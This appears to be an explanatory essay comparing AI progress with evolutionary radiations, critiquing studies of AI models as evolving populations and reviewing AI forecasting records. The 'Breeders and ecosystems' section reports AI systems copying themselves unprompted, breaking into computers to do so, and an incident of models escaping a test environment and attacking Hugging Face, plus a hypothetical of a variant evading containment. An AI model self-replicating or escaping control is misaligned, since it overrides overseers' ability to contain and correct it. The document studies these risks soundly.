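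Some biologists think the great transitions really were abrupt. Koonin (2007), in *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution*, doubts the early clock dates and proposes that life alternates between two phases. In the fast phase, organisms exchange and recombine genetic material so freely that separate lineages hardly exist. Then the exchange tapers off, and evolution slows into the familiar branching tree. Koonin's main evidence is that biologists cannot find intermediate forms or agree on the order of the deepest branches. He acknowledges that most of his colleagues explain the same pattern by ordinary but rapid branching, with the evidence of its order having since eroded.

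Compounding growth can also seem abrupt to anyone who notices it late. Frank (2016), in *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes*, gives the example of a tumour, which must double about 35 times to grow from one cell to the roughly 30 billion at which someone notices it. Five more doublings make it 32 times larger. The doubling rate stays constant throughout, but about 35 of the 40 doublings happen before anyone notices the tumour. Frank adds that some innovations make further innovation faster, in which case the acceleration is real.

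### Replaying the tape

Biologists could agree on how fast the bursts were and still disagree about whether the outcome was inevitable. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some early date and letting it run again. He thought the result would be utterly different, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". He called this dependence on particular earlier events contingency.

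The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar solutions. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he points out that bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. He thinks such cases may allow predictions about microbes on other planets.

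Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) review many more examples in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. Insect-trapping pitcher plants evolved in several unrelated groups on waterlogged, poor soils. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores, and once each in two other groups of mammals. Conway Morris argues that evolution can take many paths but reaches only a limited range of outcomes.

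A list of traits that evolved repeatedly is weak evidence without a count of the times they could have evolved but didn't. Nobody knows how many predators faced similar conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. Blount and colleagues note that one could just as easily list forms that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the human lineage. Lineages also solve the same problem in different ways. A woodpecker digs grubs out of wood with its beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long finger. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its animals came to include flightless parrots, moas and a bat that lives partly on the ground.

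Anoles provide some of the best evidence that evolution repeats itself, because whole communities of them evolved in similar ways on different islands. Jonathan Losos, who has studied them extensively, does not conclude that evolution always repeats itself. He told WashU that collecting more examples on either side is no longer useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

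Anoles on different islands evolved in similar ways partly because they were closely related. They began with much the same genes and ways of developing, so similar changes could evolve easily in all of them. Blount and colleagues found that close relatives tend to repeat one another's evolution and that distant relatives do so less often. Evolution can therefore be quite predictable within a group, even though the group itself, with its particular starting point, arose by chance.

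### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Richard Lenski was already running a small-scale version of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could perform. In 1988 he founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each day, his team moves one hundredth of every population into fresh liquid, where it doubles between six and seven times before the food runs out. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples that it can later revive. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

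Much of the change was the same in all 12 populations. Each evolved faster growth and larger cells, and mutations spread in many of the same genes, though seldom at exactly the same position. In another experiment, populations with different histories also converged when they were moved to the same new environment. After 2,000 generations on the sugar glucose, researchers took a clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone and fed them maltose, another sugar. The clones differed greatly in how well they grew at first, but after 1,000 generations those differences had largely gone.

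The ability to feed on citrate was the major exception. The liquid contains plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to do so, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for this. The ability might have come from one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population happened to have. If the cause was one rare mutation, clones from every date should be about equally likely to evolve the ability again. The team revived frozen clones from 16 points in the population's history and replayed evolution thousands of times. Only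 clones from generation 20,000 onwards evolved the ability again, so some earlier change had made it more likely.

Later work showed that the usefulness of feeding on citrate fell and then rose as the bacteria evolved. The ability would have been slightly useful to the original bacteria, but other mutations were spreading too fast for it to compete. As the population adapted to glucose, feeding on citrate became harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then the competition had eased enough for the new type to survive and improve. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that the old type lived alongside the new one for more than 10,000 generations before dying out.

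Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that this result supports Gould. Blount and colleagues themselves cite a study in which other researchers obtained new citrate-feeding bacteria, though only by prolonged and intense selection for that ability. The two findings are compatible, because the outcome depended on a particular history under Lenski's conditions, while stronger selection for citrate feeding made it much easier to reach. How contingent an outcome is therefore depends partly on the conditions and not only on the organism.

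### Sensitive is not the same as unpredictable

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use "contingent" both for unlikely events and for events that depend on something earlier. An event of the second kind can be very likely once its precondition holds. Erwin addresses a similar confusion in the debate over the Cambrian by distinguishing sensitivity to initial conditions, where a small difference at the start would have changed the outcome, from unpredictability, where nobody could have forecast it. The two properties can vary independently, which gives a grid that runs from fully deterministic to fully contingent.

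Lenski's experiments supply an example for each corner:

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Not sensitive to the start** | Growth on maltose evens out, whatever the population's past | A very rare mutation that could strike any population at any time |
| **Sensitive to the start** | A small genetic difference decides which of two lineages wins | One population learns to use citrate |

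The example of the two lineages comes from another of the 12 populations. Early on, the lineage that eventually won grew more slowly than its rival. When researchers replayed the contest, they found that it won because an interaction between two of its genes made it more likely to produce large beneficial mutations later. Someone who understood that interaction could have predicted the winner, even though the outcome depended on a small difference and growth alone pointed to the other lineage.

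The broad directions of evolution are therefore the most likely to repeat. Populations in the same conditions become better suited to them, and new ways of life tend to bring new forms. Particular solutions, such as long legs for certain perches or a trap for insects, also recur often, especially among relatives. It is much harder to predict which lineage will succeed or when a change will happen. Lenski's bacteria had access to citrate from the first day but began using it about 13 years later, assuming they doubled at their usual daily rate.

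### What the analogy would imply for AI

If the spread of language models resembled an adaptive radiation, we could infer little about its cause from the burst alone. ChatGPT's early growth is famous because ChatGPT succeeded. Meta's BlenderBot had failed months earlier, and the average chatbot of that year presumably had a much slower start. This selection bias cannot explain the results of surveys of generative AI as a whole, because they count the users of every product. But people study generative AI, rather than a technology that failed, because so many people adopted it.

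Based on the fossil evidence on triggers, we would also look for new kinds of use before looking for the collapse of older tools. This fits Levinthal's account, in which a technology develops quickly after someone moves it to a new setting, and the early history of ChatGPT, which people could try without giving up their search engines.

The analogy suggests that forecasters should do fairly well at predicting general abilities that many developers are working towards and that users reward, but badly at predicting which company or design will lead, and when. Similar results from rival laboratories would not prove that the results were inevitable. Today's leading language models descend from the transformer, so they are more like closely related anoles on neighbouring islands than distantly related woodpeckers and aye-ayes. Their similarity is weak evidence of where AI would have gone if researchers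 had settled on another design in 2017.

None of this carries over automatically. *Darwin in the machine* (2025) examines how AI researchers use evolutionary language and questions how accurate it is to assign the attributes of organisms to software. Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, whereas developers choose their goals, copy one another's successes and can spend more when progress slows. That should make the timing of AI progress easier to forecast than the timing of the citrate mutation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and no biologist could do the equivalent for a new species. (Whether AI models form an evolving population in any stricter sense is a separate question, which depends on how they inherit and vary.)

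### Whether the beginning is the best time to steer

Many early animals of the Cambrian left no descendants, and those that survived founded the major groups, so what happened then decided much about life today. Bush argues that if many outcomes were possible then, and AI is developing in the same way, people now have "maximum leverage to steer events."

The inference runs together the two properties that Erwin separates. Sensitivity means that an early action can have large effects. Steering also requires some idea of what those effects will be. Suppose an action has an effect of size E and a chance q of pushing in the intended direction, and otherwise pushes equally hard the other way. Its expected benefit is

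benefit = E × (2q − 1)

In a hypothetical example, an early action of size 10 with a 55% chance of going the right way is worth 1, and a later action of size 3 with an 80% chance is worth 1.8. The early action is worth more only if its chance rises above 59%. Bush writes that computer scientists do not know how AI will progress over the next 10 years, which suggests that q may be low for detailed plans.

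The bacteria also provide little evidence that influence is greatest at the start. The change that allowed them to evolve citrate use later had arrived by about generation 20,000, roughly two thirds of the way to the ability itself. Before that, feeding on citrate had gone from slightly beneficial to harmful. An experimenter who wanted a citrate-feeding population would have done better to intervene in the middle, but could not have known that when the experiment began in 1988.

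Hindsight creates a similar problem when we look at the Cambrian. The founders of the major groups look important because their descendants survived, but in Budd and Mann's model nothing distinguished them at the time. A visitor to the Cambrian could have greatly changed which lineages survived, but would have had no good way to choose among them. If convergence is strong, removing one lineage might only have let another take its role.

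Bush could reply that a government can pursue his aims, keeping an economic role for people and preventing AI from increasing inequality, without knowing which company will lead. The distinction between what repeats and what does not gives this reply some support. Early decisions seem more likely to affect who owns and controls AI than whether someone eventually builds a given ability, since many rivals are pursuing it at once. Early action can also keep options open, which takes less foresight than choosing among them.

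But the case for acting early then rests on how laws, markets and ownership work, because we can't tell from the Cambrian where AI is in its own history. Bush wrote in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch. If AI's burst began with the transformer, it was already six years old by then, but if it will begin with a machine that can do AI research without human help, it hasn't started yet.

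## Studies that treat AI models as an evolving population

Some researchers study AI models the way biologists study populations of organisms. A population evolves by natural selection if its members reproduce, differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and reproduce at different rates because of those differences. AI models loosely fit this description, since developers copy them, alter the copies and build on the ones that work. The researchers disagree about what counts as a member of the population, so they date its bursts of change differently.

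### Named designs, 2012 to 2024

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, by the independent researcher Theodor Spiro, counts 125 named architectures, or basic designs of neural networks, introduced from 2012 to 2024. The number of new designs peaked at 16 in 2017 and again at 19 in 2021, both before ChatGPT's release. Spiro fitted a logistic curve to the running total, which levels off at about 142 designs. The curve accounts for 99.4% of the variation in the total (R² = 0.994). If that ceiling is right, the total had reached 88% of its limit by 2024.

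This close fit is much weaker evidence than it looks. A running total can only rise, and each year's figure includes all the earlier ones, so good and bad years largely average out. If about ten new designs appeared each year at random, with no slow start and no ceiling, a straight line fitted to the running total would typically also have an R² of about 0.99.

Spiro also sees punctuated equilibrium in the yearly counts because they vary a lot, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.53. Spiro says this falls between the figures for two bursts in the fossil record, 0.79 for Cambrian trilobites and 2.19 for mammals after the dinosaurs died out, but it is lower than both.

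Chance alone would produce some of this variation. If designs appear at random at an average of 9.6 a year, the standard deviation is about √9.6, or 3.1, and the coefficient of variation is 0.32. A smooth logistic curve could produce the rest without bursts, because it has few new designs at the start and many in the middle. If three of the 125 designs date from 2012, the yearly counts on a curve with Spiro's ceiling climb from about 2 to 17 and fall back to 9, which gives a coefficient of variation of 0.56 before chance is included. If eight designs date from 2012, the curve gives 0.34, or 0.47 with chance included. The reported 0.53 is therefore about what a smooth rise and fall would produce.

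The individual peaks are not very surprising either. With three designs in 2012, the smooth curve gives about 17 new designs in 2021, close to the actual 19, and about 9 in 2017, the year of the transformer, when there were 16. Chance would produce an excess that large in about 3% of years, so the probability of at least one in 13 years is nearly 30%. There may well have been a burst in 2017, but this count is not enough to establish it.

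According to Spiro, the rate of new designs was already declining by 2024. So ChatGPT gained its users while new architectures were becoming rarer, as Anderson and Tushman's cycle would predict for an industry that has settled on a standard. But a list of architectures omits much of what changed for users, such as training models to follow instructions or to reason before answering.

### Removing one part at a time

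Spiro's other main comparison uses ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or alter one part of a model and measure how its score changes. Biologists study genes similarly, by disabling them. Spiro gathered 935 such experiments from 161 publications. Among the 568 that removed a whole part, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro compares, only 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial, but the distribution of effects has a similar shape. Spiro concludes that evolution has the same statistical structure in both cases, and that the larger share of improvements in AI models measures the advantage of directed design over blind mutation.

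The 13% figure depends on how Spiro collected the data. Anthropic's Claude extracted 795 of the experiments from papers, and 15.3% of those were improvements. Spiro gathered the other 140 by hand, and none was an improvement. If the true rate were 13%, the chance of finding none in 140 would be less than one in a hundred million.

Spiro attributes the difference to Claude's including experiments that replaced or adjusted parts, while the hand-collected experiments only removed them. But the 13% comes from removals alone. All 140 hand-collected experiments should be among the 568 removals, so the 74 or so improvements must all come from the 428 that Claude extracted. That is a rate of 17%, compared with 0% for the hand-collected removals. The hand-collected sample may understate how often removals lead to improvements, since it came from landmark papers, whose writers wanted to show that every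 part of their design mattered. Claude may also have made mistakes, such as treating a higher error rate as a higher score. Checking a sample of its entries against the papers would help settle this.

Even if the 13% figure were reliable, it would not measure the advantage of directed design. Researchers usually run ablations on a finished model to confirm that each part helps, so they expect most removals to do harm. To find out how often directed changes succeed, we would need a record of everything developers tried, including what they abandoned.

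The match with living things is also uncertain, because Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms. For the other six, including the fruit fly and yeast, whose distributions look most like AI's, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summaries. Deliberate small changes to ordinary software also produce a similarly lopsided distribution, and Spiro accepts that any system with many interdependent parts could produce this shape. The case for evolution therefore also depends on the bursts, which are doubtful, and on convergence. Spiro lists 14 features, such as attention, that were each invented at least three times by different research groups. But AI researchers read one another's papers, and Spiro treats these counts as upper bounds.

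### Founders among open models

Records of descent offer a more direct way to study inheritance. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and alter. Developers can name the parent of each model they upload. The July 2025 data cover 1.86 million models and 3.02 million links between parents and offspring.

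Cebrian studied how vision-language models, which handle images as well as text, spread through the major families of open language models. They were rare in those families through 2023 and most of 2024, then increased sharply, although they had been common elsewhere on the site well before that. If developers had been gradually converting text models, many text models should have vision-language offspring, but hardly any do:

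| Method | Offspring of text models | Vision-language models among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 22,928 | 50 | 0.22% |
| Merging (combining models) | 11,594 | 12 | 0.10% |
| Quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 10,487 | 14 | 0.13% |

Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models in the records, 1,005 (94.5%) had another vision-language model as their parent, and only 50 had a text model.

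Cebrian explains this pattern as a founder effect. In biology, when a storm carries a few birds to an island, their descendants inherit whatever traits those birds happened to have, even traits that were rare on the mainland. Among the open models, one parent model accounts for 28.2% of all fine-tunings from one vision-language model to another, and the top three account for 48.9%. Their dominance weakened as developers began to use a wider range of parents.

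The exact shares are uncertain. The counts for individual parents imply a total of about 1,480 such fine-tunings, but the 94.5% is based on 1,005, so the two calculations cannot be using the same sample. The most popular parent, Donut, is also unusual for a family of language models, because the Korean company Naver built it to read documents. Part of the concentration therefore comes from a specialised tool rather than from chatbots adapted to process images.

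The larger problem is that about 60% of vision-language releases have no recorded parent. Some may be new lineages, but developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an image-processing component to an existing text model. If they don't name the text model as the parent, the new model appears in the records as a founder. If a third of the releases without a parent were made this way, text models would have 20 more offspring for every 100 vision-language releases, far more than the few recorded. Cebrian acknowledges that missing parents can inflate the number of founders and hide transfers from text models.

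The low conversion rate is also less surprising because fine-tuning usually adjusts the numbers a model already contains, and a text model has no component that takes in images. The 0.2% therefore suggests that adding vision took a separate engineering step, but it doesn't measure how much vision-language models build on text models. The timing of that step varied widely. Google's Gemma family had its first vision-language model about one month after its first text model, while the Chinese GLM family took about 26 months. A forecast that the major families would gain vision would have been correct, but its timing could easily have been wrong by two years for a particular family.

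The sharp rise in 2024 and 2025 therefore occurred when an ability that already existed elsewhere on the site reached one part of the population late and was then copied rapidly. We can't tell from these records whether the models behind ChatGPT or Claude developed in the same way, because their developers do not publish them for others to copy.

### Entropy as a test for upheavals

Baciak and colleagues count neither designs nor files but how much people use each AI system in each setting. As a formula, their entropy test declares a punctuation, or sudden upheaval, when

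dH/dt > λ, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is each system's share of total use, H is the entropy (zero when one system accounts for all use), dH/dt is the rate of change of H, and λ is the critical rate.

Suppose that one system has 90% of use and ten others have 1% each, which gives an entropy of 0.56. A year later the leader has 50% and the others have 5% each, which gives an entropy of 1.84. This rise of about 1.3 in a year is a punctuation if the critical rate, λ, is 1, but ordinary change if λ is 2. Baciak and colleagues write that entropy rose far faster than the critical rate after the launch of ChatGPT, and again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek challenged assumptions about how much AI had to cost. They give no value for λ and no measurement of entropy, so these are examples they chose rather than results of the test. If ChatGPT mainly drew users away from many small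 products, entropy would have fallen.

The test can also wrongly identify an ordinary update as an upheaval. Suppose everyone uses one model, and its developer moves them all to a successor over two months. Halfway through, each version accounts for half of the use, and entropy has risen from zero to 0.69. This is a rate of about 8 a year, six times that in the first example, although users may hardly have noticed the change. The result therefore depends on whether the researcher counts two versions as one system and how long a period they measure.

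Baciak and colleagues also claim to prove that AI must split into species. They score each system on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national rules, and weight these qualities differently in different places. A regulated bank in Europe might care most about trust, and a start-up in Silicon Valley about capability. They conclude that the best systems for the two must differ. That does not follow for the models on offer, because if one of them scores highest on all four qualities, it is the best choice whatever the weights. Different rules may still encourage specialised models, but measuring how much would require market data.

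The timing of the bursts depends largely on what is counted. Architectures peak in 2017 and 2021, vision-language models take off in the open families in 2024, and Baciak and colleagues choose upheavals in use from 2022 and 2025. Only the measure of use puts a break at ChatGPT's launch, and nobody has calculated it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these studies, people decide which models to copy and alter. *Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in PNAS in April 2026, makes the strongest theoretical claim, that AI may soon evolve without people making these decisions. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

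According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, today's models already meet the minimum conditions for evolution, because developers can copy them, the copies can vary, and people are more likely to reuse some variants than others. Since these conditions are easy to meet, Müller and colleagues put more weight on who does the selecting. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and the ones that copy themselves best become common whether or not anybody wants them. One of their examples is Tierra, which Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes as a digital soup. Small programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve without anybody choosing among the programs.

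Müller and colleagues do not think breeding is safe either. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may well make them harder to control. An organism can also do harm without great intelligence, as the rabies virus does by changing the behaviour of the mammals it infects. And imperfect control over reproduction favours the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

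A hypothetical example shows how quickly such an escape could happen. Suppose each round of a containment measure destroys 99% of the ordinary copies of a self-replicating program but only 50% of a rare variant, which starts as one copy in a million. The survivors then multiply until the population returns to its original size. Each round makes the variant 50 times more common relative to the other copies, so it makes up about 0.25% of the population after two rounds, 11% after three and 86% after four. Such evolution could produce a discontinuity that few people foresaw, but only if a program was already reproducing outside human control.

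Boudry, a philosopher, replies that AI is domesticated, not feral. In an excerpt on Human Progress, he argues that people have domesticated an animal if they control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated. He developed this view earlier with Simon Friederich. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, and that people can select AI for obedience as they selected dogs for tameness.

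The two sides disagree about particular systems as well as definitions. Müller and colleagues think that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and saves the promising versions, moves AI closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that which versions survive depends largely on their scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. The process therefore still counts as breeding under Müller and colleagues' own definition.

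Open models are a harder case because anyone can copy and alter them. Müller and colleagues compare the situation to an ecology in which users, hobbyists, competitors and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred crops and animals without central control, and that a harmful model would still reflect the aims of whoever bred it. The Hugging Face records fit his description, since people produced the fine-tuned models by choosing a parent and training it. But his answer is about whether selection is blind. It is less reassuring about safety, because if thousands of people breed models, one careless person may be enough to release something that copies itself.

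Boudry also argues that selecting for ability need not make a system harder to control, because decades of breeding better chess programs has not made them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with access to a computer can run commands and copy files.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts this but says that breeders judged animals the same way for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. Unlike a dangerous trait in a single dog, however, a flaw in a model is present in every copy. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses.

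Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, though it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. A commenter on Boudry's essay makes a similar point about an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An escape shows that control can fail, but feral evolution would also require the systems to keep reproducing and their copies to inherit differences that affect which ones spread.

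The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how close that point is. Both consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Neither this distinction nor the entropy test has an agreed threshold.

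### Would it be a major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, a term that Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith popularized in 1995. Examples include the arrival of DNA and the step from single cells to multicellular organisms. Open Forum counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, and another would certainly be a change in kind.

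Brooks doubts that AI has reached a major evolutionary transition. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems are growing larger and more complex, and that agents now work in teams, which makes it harder to say what a single AI is. Brooks replies that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition. He thinks a new realm of intelligent life would qualify, as would a close enough union of people and machines.

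*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* offers a more precise test by separating changes in how information is stored and transmitted from those that also produce a new, higher-level unit of selection. When single cells formed bodies, for example, selection began to act on whole bodies. Chatbots may already have changed how people store and pass on information. A team of agents would be a new unit only if it reproduced as a whole and its members no longer spread separately. None of the studies of existing models shows this, so the rise of chatbots since 2022 does not meet the stricter standard of producing a new unit of selection.

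### What design and copying change

AI development also differs from biological evolution because developers can direct changes and pass on what they learn. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare evolution with and without these advantages in a mathematical model. In every generation, each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that choose the successful one reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability p, and f is the inherited probability of choosing it. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. With any other f, it falls behind the best possible lineage in each generation by

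loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For example, suppose the environment changes and p becomes 0.8, but almost everyone has inherited an f of 0.5. The loss is 0.19 per generation. If one individual in a million already has the ideal f of 0.8, its descendants need about 72 generations on average to become as common as the rest. If one in a billion has it, they need about 107. Change under Darwinian evolution therefore depends heavily on whether a suitable variant already exists and how rare it is.

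In the second process, associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, individuals can learn and their offspring inherit what they have learned. If each generation closes half of the remaining gap, f reaches 0.79 after five generations, and no individual has to start with the right value. Lo and Zhao add a third process, in which agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This process is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough.

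Directed design on its own predicts an acceleration more readily than a jump. In the model, the loss shrinks at a steady long-run rate, and a better search method raises that rate. More search also has diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

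Directed search, unlike blind selection, can also go wrong if the agents test their variants against the wrong target. More search then leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. Natural selection acts on actual outcomes, so it may correct the mistake, but slowly. Developers who select models by benchmark scores run the same risk, so a steep rise in scores could partly reflect faster optimisation for the benchmark.

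Copying between lineages changes the analogy further. Animals inherit genes from their parents, but bacteria can also pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from different kinds of bacteria, and Brooks expects that AI could do something similar with useful code. AI developers already borrow methods from one another and even merge whole models, so model lineages form a network more than a branching tree. An abandoned design can also be revived if its description survives, unlike an extinct species.

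Copying can make the timing of progress much more predictable, as a simple example shows. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance per year of discovering a useful method. A laboratory that works alone waits 20 years on average, but the wait could easily be 5 years or 40. If all ten copy the first discovery immediately, the average wait is only 2.5 years, typically varying by about 2 years either way. Without copying, only about 12% of laboratories would have the method after 2.5 years. It is still just as hard to predict which laboratory will be first. Copying also makes adoption look more sudden, because all ten laboratories change at once instead of one by one over decades.

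Models with shared origins can also share weaknesses. In a companion study, Spiro asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.77. If leading models also share a flaw in their basic approach, progress could stall at every company at once. Biological lineages that have been separate for millions of years are less likely to fail together.

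The calculation for ten laboratories assumes that they share their discoveries. If each laboratory kept its discoveries secret and nobody could work them out from the finished product, the laboratories would be more like separate biological lineages, and the arrival of a new method would depend much more on luck.

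## Forecasting records: how predictable the course of AI has been

If AI left its earlier course around 2022, the change should have surprised people who had extrapolated that course. Their written forecasts are a useful check because no one could choose a curve to fit the outcome in advance. But surprise is imperfect evidence, since a forecaster may know little about the subject or may have misjudged the slope of a steady trend. A forecaster could also foresee models' test scores and still be astonished by how many people used them, or foresee both and misjudge the effects.

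### Before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and two tests of machine vision.

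Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. When the forecasters answered, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, but the best model reached 68%. They had considered scores as high as these two very unlikely. Systems also improved slightly faster than expected at recognising videos, but slightly more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

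The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, so it came about three years early. The miss was this large partly by chance, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate forecast without that limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

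This surprise was about capability, and it came five months before ChatGPT. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in between, and the results fell well within the range he had forecast. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the record on MATH rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, at his 66th percentile. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, did slightly better than his, but Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low.

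This evidence covers only two questions, and Steinhardt graded his own forecasts. Still, if GPT-4 had been a break in these abilities, it should have surprised everyone who made a forecast in July 2022, but it did not surprise those who had already taken Minerva into account. One participant in the Hypermind contest had withdrawn from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

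Few of these forecasters had to consider how widely people would use AI. Steinhardt's contest covered test scores and computing power, and AI Impacts told the researchers in its surveys to "Think feasibility, not adoption." One exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, he imagined hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots by 2026. ChatGPT alone had about 350 million users by the end of 2024, so mass use was foreseeable, though it came sooner than in his scenario.

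Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of the essay's mistakes. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not materialise. (Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge.)

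### Expert dates that kept moving closer

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks some respondents when every occupation could be automated.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
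|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out during that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date had moved 13 years earlier by October 2023, after fourteen months that AI Impacts called "eventful". The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but AI Impacts had also increased the number of venues from two to six and respondents from 738 to 2,778, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

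Using ChatGPT may have persuaded many researchers of something that test scores had not, even though the abilities behind it were several months old. The shift in forecasts looks like surprise at what the models could do, but the 2022 respondents answered at around the time of Minerva's large gain on MATH and still gave almost the same date as respondents had in 2016.

The forecast dates are less trustworthy than the changes in them. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet in the latest survey the date for automating all occupations is 56 years later than the date for automating all tasks. The choice of question therefore affects the dates more than eight years of AI progress did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects as a weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that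 optimists are more likely to take part.

These researchers moved their forecast dates earlier three times in a row, though people who use all the available evidence should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. Three random changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers habitually underestimate AI.

AI Impacts published the latest median in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

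### Forecasts that were too slow

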